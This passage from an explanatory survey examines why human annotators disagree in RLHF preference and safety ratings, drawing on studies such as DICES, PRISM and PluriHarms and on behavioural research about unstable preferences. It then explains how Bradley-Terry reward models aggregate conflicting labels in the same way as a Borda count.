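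Safety ratings allow a cleaner comparison, because everyone can judge the same conversations. In the main part of *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States each rated 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104. Raters answered 16 specific safety questions about each conversation, and a single "unsafe" answer made the rater's overall verdict unsafe.

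Safety ratings sometimes differ sharply by race. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, and the two groups had only 23 and 25 people.

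In a broader analysis, they studied 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India. The table shows how the odds of rating a conversation as less safe varied with the rater's background. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and intervals that include 1 are compatible with no difference.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian and White raters | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
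| Indigenous and White raters | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| Latine and White raters | 1.28 | 0.89 to 1.86 |
| Black and White raters | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| East Asian and White raters | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Women and men | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 |
| Older and younger raters (linear trend) | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.74 |

Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe, although the reverse was true in the lynching example. Only ten raters were Indigenous. The analysis also didn't separate ethnicity from country, so part of the gap between South Asian and White raters may reflect a difference between India and the United States. The ethnic differences also depended on gender. South Asian women gave more "unsafe" ratings than White raters, and East Asian women gave fewer.

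### Differences between people in the same group

Demographic background leaves most of the variation between individual raters unexplained. On the same scale as the table above, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average had 2.33 times the odds of giving a less safe rating. When Homan and colleagues controlled for demographics and their interactions, this fell only to 2.25. Two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity can therefore easily differ more than the average man and the average woman.

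Annotators' background looks more important on a different measure from the same analysis. Demographics, education and the phase of data collection together accounted for nearly 30% of the variation in ratings. But phase had the largest effects, and it determined the conversations people rated, so it is unclear how much of the variation demographics accounted for.

Another way to measure a group's influence is to check whether its members agree with one another more than with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) did this in *GRASP* for the 104 raters who judged the 350 conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is zero when agreement is no better than chance. They divided agreement within the group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means the group shares a view to some extent.

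| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Generation Z | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.97 |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White raters | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither gender nor age had a significant effect on its own. Only the ratio for White men stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests. Asian women agreed with people outside their group more than with one another. Even among White men, agreement was low, with an alpha of only 0.218. However, alpha tends to be low when one verdict is much more common than the other, and White men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe.

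This fits with the finding that younger raters were stricter, because a group can be stricter on average while its members disagree about which conversations are unsafe.

Geography mattered more in a second dataset, in which about 4,300 people from 21 countries judged whether social media comments were offensive. The ratio was 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, but 1.00 for the region around China. Agreement within the North American and sub-Saharan African groups was still only about 0.14.

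An annotator's past ratings predict their later ones better than their demographic profile does. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested language models trained to predict individual annotators' ratings. Demographic details improved the predictions mainly for annotators with a unique combination of attributes, which suggests the models used the details to identify individuals and learned little about what groups have in common.

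These studies support the claim that annotators differ systematically, but they give much weaker support to the claim that annotators differ by demographic group. Ratings also vary widely within groups, and without repeat ratings it is unclear whether this variation comes from personal taste, as the view predicts, or from carelessness.

### When several answers are acceptable

Some labels conflict only because annotators have to choose a winner. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Both years are defensible, but if annotators must choose and most pick 1957, then 1963 becomes the worse answer.

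The general argument is short. Let $A(x,y)$ be the share of people who find answer $y$ to prompt $x$ acceptable, and let $V(x)$ be the set of answers that are valid under some legitimate reading of the prompt. Choosing a single winner means picking

$$y^* = \arg\max_y A(x,y)$$

If $V(x)$ contains several answers, $y^*$ can be only one of them. We can't tell which answers are valid from the share of people who accept each one, because an answer that 30% of people accept might be wrong, or it might be right on a reading that 30% of people share. Chua and colleagues claim only that pooled scores can't identify the valid minority answers, not that every minority answer is valid.

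They tested this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on topics from local online discussions. Three people judged each of three model-written answers to a prompt and could accept any number of them. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support. Choosing one winner per prompt made the answers in the first position look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 for the second and 14 for the third, but majorities accepted the three on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. Ties are common with only three judges, so the tie-breaking rule may explain part of the apparent dominance.

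The 79% figure is weaker evidence of different cultural readings than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of the answers. If every judgement had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The result shows that people found most of the answers acceptable. The evidence for distinct readings comes from the reasons participants wrote down.

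Standard RLHF also gives the losing answer a lower score rather than discarding it. Since only the gaps between scores have meaning, that score still doesn't distinguish a good answer that narrowly lost to another good one from a bad answer that narrowly beat another bad one. A forced choice between two acceptable answers also invites people to decide on small points of taste, where their labels are most likely to conflict.

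### Keeping disagreement, and the problem of unclear instructions

Researchers in language processing first treated disagreement between annotators as noise to remove, and some later found that it could improve their models. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), even if it had no other benefit, because it reflects the range of human values. Reducing several labels to one creates a false consensus, which a model with a very large audience may then spread.

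People who hold this view want developers to treat preference collection like a survey by defining a population, setting recruitment quotas and publishing each annotator's labels. When a system has to make one decision, they suggest following courts, which issue a single ruling but also publish dissenting opinions.

This argument is strongest when annotators, in Coyne's terms, represent the public. It is weaker when their job is to provide evidence about facts, because a mistaken label about whether two medicines are safe to combine has no value in itself.

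One objection is that some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. One annotator may take "better" to mean more useful to the particular user, while another takes it to mean more suitable for the general public. They could have identical values and still give opposite labels, and keeping both labels would preserve a flaw in the task.

Xu, Santosh and Plank accept part of this. They count misread instructions, carelessness and interface problems as errors, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce. They want to keep the disagreement that comes from real ambiguity and subjectivity, but admit that it is hard to tell apart from error in practice. The DICES paper and *GRASP* report the same difficulty with their own results.

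There is also no good estimate of how much disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank say that annotation errors account for fewer than 25% of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They rely on *Diverging Preferences*, where the errors category covers faults in the models' answers, so the share due to annotators' mistakes could be higher or lower. Better guidelines also wouldn't settle the cases that involve an ambiguous prompt, about a fifth of the total, because annotators have no way to find out what the user wanted.

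Instructions can also make annotators agree when they want different things. If a developer told Ana and Ben to choose the shorter of two equally accurate answers, they would agree on the first pair in the table. Ben would still rather read the long answer, but his label would record the developer's preference instead of his own. A developer with a clear policy may want that, but it is a poor way to learn what users like.

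The DICES ratings show how hard it is to tell whether raters misunderstood a standard or rejected it. The majority verdict differed from the label of Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Independent slips would mostly cancel out among 104 raters, so a gap this one-sided points to a systematic difference. But the experts came from the group that writes the rating guidelines, so they may have either understood the rules better than the raters did or applied a stricter standard than the raters would have chosen.

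## The view that many labels are not stable preferences

Both views so far assume that annotators have preferences and that their labels record them, more or less accurately. Behavioural scientists have long doubted that people's survey answers and choices record existing preferences. People answer questions they have never thought about, and they often work out what they prefer only when someone asks. If annotators do the same, some labels don't reflect any preference, and others depend on how the developer asked the question.

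### Answers without opinions

Some of the first evidence came from political surveys. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had all answered by tossing a coin.

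The least stable answers concerned whether government or private business should run things like housing and electrical power. People's first answers predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers would have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that a small group, less than 20% of the electorate on this question, had firm opinions and a large group answered at random. Researchers call the random answers non-attitudes. This explanation fitted the housing and power question almost perfectly and the other questions less well, probably because a few people had really changed their minds.

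Guessing is hard to detect in individuals. Suppose 20 of 100 people have a firm opinion and the other 80 guess. A quarter of the guessers, or 20 people, will give the same answer three times by luck, so half of the 40 people who look consistent have no opinion.

Converse found that people who had raised a topic themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers than others to the same questions about it, so bad question wording alone probably doesn't explain the instability. Answers were also more stable on jobs and race than on foreign aid, which was remote from most people's lives. By analogy, annotators should be fairly reliable when one answer is plainly better, and least reliable on abstract or unfamiliar questions.

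### Preferences that depend on the question

People can care about an outcome and still have no fixed ranking of the options. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

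On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

The students reversed 83% of the time after choosing the safer bet and 6% of the time after choosing the riskier one, whereas careless mistakes would produce reversals in both directions. They also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them, so they weren't indifferent between the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter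 reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave final ones. They still reversed 56% of the time after choosing the safer bet.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) concludes that people often assemble a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In one of his examples, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people received the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Discussing bets that people rank differently when choosing than when pricing, Slovic cautions that there is no reason to regard the choice as the true preference and the price as the distorted one.

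Annotators for MultiPref compared two answers directly, while those for HelpSteer2 scored each answer separately. Slovic's results suggest that the same people might have ranked the answers differently under the two procedures.

### Choices that go round in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that nobody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such cycles. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. At each step the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24. Participants saw the chances only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out, and many people chose the bigger prize. The difference in chances between the first gamble and the last was obvious.

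One participant, who saw each pair 20 times over five weeks, chose the bigger prize 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of the time in the four pairs of neighbouring gambles. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to score gaps of 1.10, 1.73, 1.39 and 1.73. The gaps add up to 5.95, so the formula predicts that the participant would choose the $5 gamble over the $4 gamble more than 99% of the time, but the participant did so only 15% of the time.

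An annotator could behave in the same way by picking the better-written answer when the difference in accuracy is small and the more accurate answer when it is large. Tversky's results don't show how common this is, because he selected eight of 18 students who had shown signs of the pattern in a first session. Six of the eight then produced cycles, and the result was statistically significant for five.

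Such data may also come from preferences that are orderly at any one time but change between choices. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine an academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearest meeting place. Her rankings on the three days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over time, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A in two thirds of the choices between each pair, although her ranking is orderly every day.

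If someone has an orderly ranking on each occasion, their choice rates must satisfy

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1$$

The academic's rates come to exactly 1. For Tversky's participant, the rates on the first, third and fifth gambles come to 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. That exceeds the limit of 1, but by less than the standard error, which is about 0.17 with 20 trials per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues tested many sets of human and animal choices and found no more violations than chance would produce. On their account, people's preferences shift but are coherent at any given moment. Whatever shifts them is hidden context for a reward model, just as an annotator's identity is.

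### Four kinds of label

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF. They argue that developers should check whether labels are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them, and they distinguish four kinds of response. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored model answers on a slider. Each example shows one person's scores for the same answer on different occasions.

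| Kind of response | What happens | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator judges by whatever is salient at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
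| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the task or the answer | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The neutral reply about Kanye could seem balanced or evasive, so both scores are defensible, but the greeting's scores have no such explanation.

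Repeating questions won't catch every problem, because annotators who understand "helpful" differently can each be consistent. Developers would also have to ask annotators how they understood the word. Ghafouri and colleagues count such differences in understanding as a fault in the measurement, whereas proponents of the previous view would often treat them as differences in what people want.

### Different ratings for the same answer

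Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which one person had scored answers to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because only 65 of the 136 pairs also had the same answer. The different answers in the other pairs may well have deserved different scores. The paper's appendix reports a much higher rate, with 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) differing by at least 15 points. Differences between answers probably explain this too, since several models answered each opening message in PRISM.

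The clearest cases are the 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The team read and classified each case.

| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
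| Questions about values | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

These percentages describe only inconsistent ratings. The team selected the 44 cases because their scores differed, and doesn't report how many identical items received similar scores. The greeting with three scores yields three pairs, so one person may account for three of the 44 cases.

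The coding rule also creates part of the link between content and category. The coders called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, and such a preference is hard to think of for a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the coding was interpretive, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same. They are mainly concerned with judgements about values, but all 25 non-attitudes involved small talk or facts. The evidence on values consists of three constructed preferences and one unsettled view.

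PRISM's scores also come from a slider rather than paired comparisons. A person who gives an answer 50 one day and 100 the next may be using the slider differently, or comparing the answer with others on the screen. Paired comparisons remove differences in slider use, since only the order matters. But they can also make labels less stable, because someone who would give two greetings almost the same score has to pick one, and could easily pick the other next time.

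### Different ratings for reworded prompts

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. There were 673 comparisons, from 100 people and only seven pairs of prompts. In 240 (35.7%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

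The total includes differences that a careful rater should make. One researcher on the team decided that the prompts in three pairs asked for essentially the same thing, while one prompt was worse in each of the other four pairs. By the definitions in the appendix, 106 of the large differences came from people correctly rating the worse prompt as more harmful. The team's stricter count of strong inconsistencies is 78, or 11.6%, made up of 47 gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and 31 cases in which someone rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

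Two differently worded prompts asked for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points for 24% of raters, and the average fell from 79.6 for the first wording to 64.7 for the second. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app also produced gaps of more than 30 points for 22% of raters, but their averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The differences between the app ratings therefore look like noise that averages out, whereas the change in the reactor wording lowered ratings overall.

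The prompts in an "equivalent" pair differed slightly in meaning. One of the app questions said that the researcher would not exploit the flaws, and the other asked for detailed steps. A rater could reasonably see a difference, but hardly one that justifies the drop from 93 to 12 in one person's ratings.

### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

If unstable labels lean in one direction, collecting more of them won't help. Ghafouri and colleagues report such a lean in the PluriHarms data. They sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$

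$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{variance expected for random prompts rated by } a}$$

A value near 1 means someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1. Annotators below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than those above it, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. No demographic or psychological trait predicted inconsistency well enough to be useful for screening.

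This measure captures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, not whether they repeat their judgements. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones will have a large spread. The upper limit of the scale could also create the link between apparent consistency and harsher ratings. Suppose one rater gives the five prompts in a theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five less harmful prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A second rater agrees about the order but is 30 points stricter. The scale stops at 100, so the second rater's scores for the theme are 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The variance within the theme falls from 200 to 16, while the variance over all ten prompts falls only from 1,100 to 684. Dividing the first variance by the second gives about 0.18 for the first rater and 0.02 for the second. The stricter rater looks far more consistent, although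 neither has contradicted themselves.

We can't tell from the published results how much of the correlation comes from this ceiling effect. In a fairer test, people would rate the same prompts again, and researchers would compare strict and lenient raters whose scores are not close to either end of the scale.

The paper's best-known statistic has a similar weakness. To test how inconsistency affects majority verdicts, the team repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the team drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% counts all 28, the simulation covered about 150 prompts, and removing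 the less consistent half flipped only about 11% of them.

Some prompts near the midpoint would flip with any change of annotators, and the paper doesn't report how many flip when a random half is removed. It also doesn't show whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Repeating paired comparisons

The most direct test is to show annotators the same pair of answers twice. Few projects do this, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports the small retest mentioned earlier, in which ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days.

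The participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 77% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 61% to 87% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 79% |

The intervals should be somewhat wider, because they treat the judgements as independent even though each person contributed several. The gap between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. The researchers still acted on it by testing their reward model only on strong preferences.

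People were judging answers to their own questions, so a lack of interest probably doesn't explain the changes. But the task may have been unusually hard, because the answers differed in how much personal information they used, and someone may welcome that one day and find it intrusive the next. With so few people and such an unusual task, 68% is a poor guide to how stable preference labels are in general.

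Over longer periods, an annotator's standards may drift. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each segment. The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert put the boundaries in similar places each time (kappas of 0.47 to 0.73) but chose labels much less consistently (kappas of 0.17 to 0.29). The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. In two of the myths, many of the changes came from starting the same function one step earlier or later, which suggests that the expert's judgement of where one stage ends and the next begins was shifting. The study covers only one person, doing a very different task from choosing between chatbot answers, and it doesn't show that the expert's standards moved steadily in any direction.

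Fatigue and the order in which answers are shown could also make labels unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether people change their choice when the two answers swap places, and warn that time pressure encourages shortcuts, but they measured neither effect. If 20% of labels go to the answer on the left regardless of content, and positions are random, this is equivalent to a 10% random flip rate. A tired annotator's habit of choosing the longer answer would instead bias the labels towards longer answers.

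### Weak preferences and better noise models

Someone who picks A three times in four still seems to prefer A. Tversky defined preference as choosing one option more than half the time, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent this person's choices with a score gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences that vary because the person weighs legitimate considerations differently. They object that the same model also treats guesses and reactions to irrelevant wording as weak preferences.

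Guesses and weak preferences are hard to tell apart. Converse's typical result, in which 65% of people took the same side twice, fits a population where 30% have firm opinions and 70% guess, but it also fits one where everybody has a preference and answers in line with it only 77% of the time. If the two sides are equally popular and each answer is independent of the last, the two populations produce the same pattern of answers even over three interviews.

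| Result | 30% firm, 70% guess | Everyone picks their side 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer twice | 65% | 65% |
| Same answer three times | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Same answer four times | 39% | 36% |
| Two answers each way in four interviews | 26% | 18% |

A single retest therefore can't show that annotators lack preferences. Researchers would need at least four judgements of the same pair from each person, and enough people to detect fairly small differences.

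Pure guessing is also less harmful to training than it sounds. If 70% of labels are coin tosses, vote shares change as much as they would if 35% of labels were flipped at random. The developer would need about 11 times as many labels as it would without guessing, but the better answer would still get more votes.

More elaborate noise models can, for example, estimate how reliable each annotator is or how difficult each item is. Some evidence suggests that individual ratings contain information these models could use. In *PluriHarms*, predictions tailored to individual annotators were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus, which would be unlikely if most ratings were guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but argue that a label with no information about values should be treated differently from one that is informative only under a particular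 wording.

The argument is strongest when the way of asking changes a whole group's answers. In the road safety example, a larger sample would make the 67% and 4% estimates more precise, but the developer would still have to decide which procedure to trust. Repetition alone may not remove such effects. According to Slovic, economists tried for years to eliminate preference reversals with better incentives and clearer instructions, and finally succeeded in experimental markets that combined repetition with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

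## What a single reward model learns from contradictory labels

Whatever made the annotators disagree, the reward model has to turn their labels into one score per answer. The cause matters in judging whether that score is good, but we can't tell the cause from the vote shares.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" to include the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, the day of the week and a momentary misjudgement, since none of these is in the reward model's input. The concept therefore covers all three views of disagreement.

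Let $u(a,z)$ be the value of answer $a$ to an annotator in hidden context $z$. The annotator picks the answer with the higher value, so the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$ is

$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big]$$

with ties counting as half. Training fits the scores to these shares without any information about $z$.

### Why the scores follow a Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by how often each beats the others on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels ranks answers in the same order. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results and give a short proof. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give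 each answer any score.

1. For one pair, the slope of the training loss with respect to $r_a$ is $\sigma(r_a - r_b) - p(a,b)$, the predicted share minus the observed one.
2. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero for each answer, so $\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b p(a,b)$.
3. Count each answer's comparison with itself as a tie, which adds one half to both sides. The right side divided by the number of answers is now the Borda count. The left side is $f(r_a)$, where $f(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r_b)$ is the same function for every answer.
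4. Since $f$ always rises with $t$, the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

Suppose three of five annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against each rival | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.24 |

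Most annotators prefer A to either alternative, but B gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last. The fitted scores imply that 58% of annotators would pick B over A, but 60% pick A.

The winner would change if the developer replaced the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, a routine step in preparing the data. A would then win both of its contests and come first. Halpern and colleagues point out that majority voting turns the procedure into a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins.

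The three annotators who like A best could also put A in the lead by falsely marking C above B, which would lower B's average to 40%. C would also outrank B, even though all five annotators prefer B to C. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting.

The fitted scores in the table are finite only because the annotators disagree. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, give the exact condition for finite scores. Every answer must be connected to every other by a chain in which at least one annotator preferred each answer to the next. In CoVal, a preference dataset from OpenAI, 1,320 of 1,399 sets of judgements met this condition.

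### When the ranking matches average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the scores at least rank answers by how much they benefit people on average. Annotator $z$'s value for answer $a$ is the average value plus a deviation, $u(a,z) = \bar{u}(a) + \epsilon(a)$. The Borda order matches the order of average benefit if the deviations are independent and identically distributed across answers and if small differences in average value always shift some votes.

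This is because the difference between two such deviations is symmetric around zero and has the same distribution for every pair of answers. An answer's vote share against any opponent then depends only on the gap between their average values. The answer with the higher average value gets a larger vote share against every opponent, so it also has the higher Borda count.

This condition fits the noise view well, because an annotator who misjudges every answer by a random amount of similar size meets it. People with different tastes usually don't meet it. Ana's and Ben's deviations, for example, depend on the length of the answer. The ranking may still be correct, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

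Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the failure with an assistant that helps school students apply to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the mention is worth +10 to the 20% of users who might qualify and −1 to the other 80%, who find it a small distraction, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. But an answer that includes it loses 80% of comparisons with an otherwise identical answer, so the fitted reward model scores it 1.39 points lower.

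Now suppose the mention is worth only +2 to the low-income students. The average benefit falls to −0.4, so leaving the mention out is better, but every label stays the same. No method can use these labels to tell the two cases apart. The general theorem is that any procedure that learns only from comparisons, even unlimited ones, will misrank some answers' average benefit in some population.

Real annotators are less predictable than this, and their inconsistency carries some information about how much they care. If each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, users who value the mention at +10 nearly always pick it and users who value it at −1 pick it 27% of the time, so it is chosen 41.5% of the time overall. Lowering the +10 to +2 reduces that share only to 39.1%, although the average benefit changes from positive to negative. A population in which everyone values the mention at −0.34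 would also produce 41.5%. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that even with just two annotators and two answers, any method's error in estimating the average reward can be arbitrarily large for some choice of annotators.

Halpern and colleagues bound how much benefit developers can lose in this way. Let values run from 0 to 1, and let $\eta$ measure how reliably annotators pick the answer they value more. In the worst case, the best answer's average value exceeds the Borda winner's by a factor that grows at least linearly and at most quadratically with $\eta$. With one comparison per annotator, no method can guarantee a factor much below $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. More reliable annotators therefore make the guarantee worse, because their labels contain less information about how strong their preferences are.

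Ignoring the strength of preferences also has an advantage. The Borda count is equivalent to averaging each answer's percentile across all the annotators' rankings, so someone who cares enormously about an answer can do no more than rank it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a method that gave extreme preferences their full weight could also be dangerous, since it would cater to whoever felt most strongly.

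A single reward model can undervalue answers that divide people. In a simulation by the same team, answers had positions from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's value equalled its position. Above 0.8, the value was twice the position for half the annotators and zero for the rest. An answer at 0.9 was worth more on average than one at 0.7, but its Borda count was lower, at 0.5 compared with 0.8. Ordinary training produced scores that closely followed the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues mention a classic criticism of the Borda count, that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people love or hate.

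### Cycles that no score can fit

Suppose three equal groups of annotators each hold one of the academic's three daily rankings of meeting places: ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although every annotator is consistent.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same vote shares to show why no set of scores can fit. Each two-thirds majority requires a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69, so the gaps around the loop should add up to 2.08. But $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A)$ is zero for any scores. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts a 50–50 split on each pair, so a reward model can't distinguish this population from one in which everybody guesses.

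*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. Any cycle of more than three answers contains a cycle of three, so researchers only need to check triples.

Scores can fail to match the vote shares even without a cycle. In the five-annotator example, the majority's order is A, B, C, but the fitted scores put B first.

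Dong and colleagues add that the problem depends on how finely the reward model distinguishes answers. A reward model usually converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that. Answers with the same embedding must get the same score, so some conflicts between labels average out. A more detailed embedding captures more of what people care about but also exposes more conflicts that no score can fit. On ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot conversations, the team found that more detailed embeddings reduced the error from missing information but increased the error from conflicting labels. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Jokes and sushi are matters of taste, so these datasets probably contain more conflict than comparisons of factual answers would.

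### Duplicates and unanimous preferences

Because the Borda count averages over opponents, an answer's rank depends on which other answers the developer included. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 57.5%. If the developer adds a near copy of C that fares the same against A and B, A's average stays at 60% but B's rises to 63.3%. B now ranks above A, even though annotators' preferences between the two haven't changed.

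Near copies are common because language models often produce many versions of one answer. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard training is sensitive to near copies and propose giving less weight to answers in crowded regions of the embedding space. They tested this on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators. Adding near copies shifted the scores from standard training much more than those from the weighted method.

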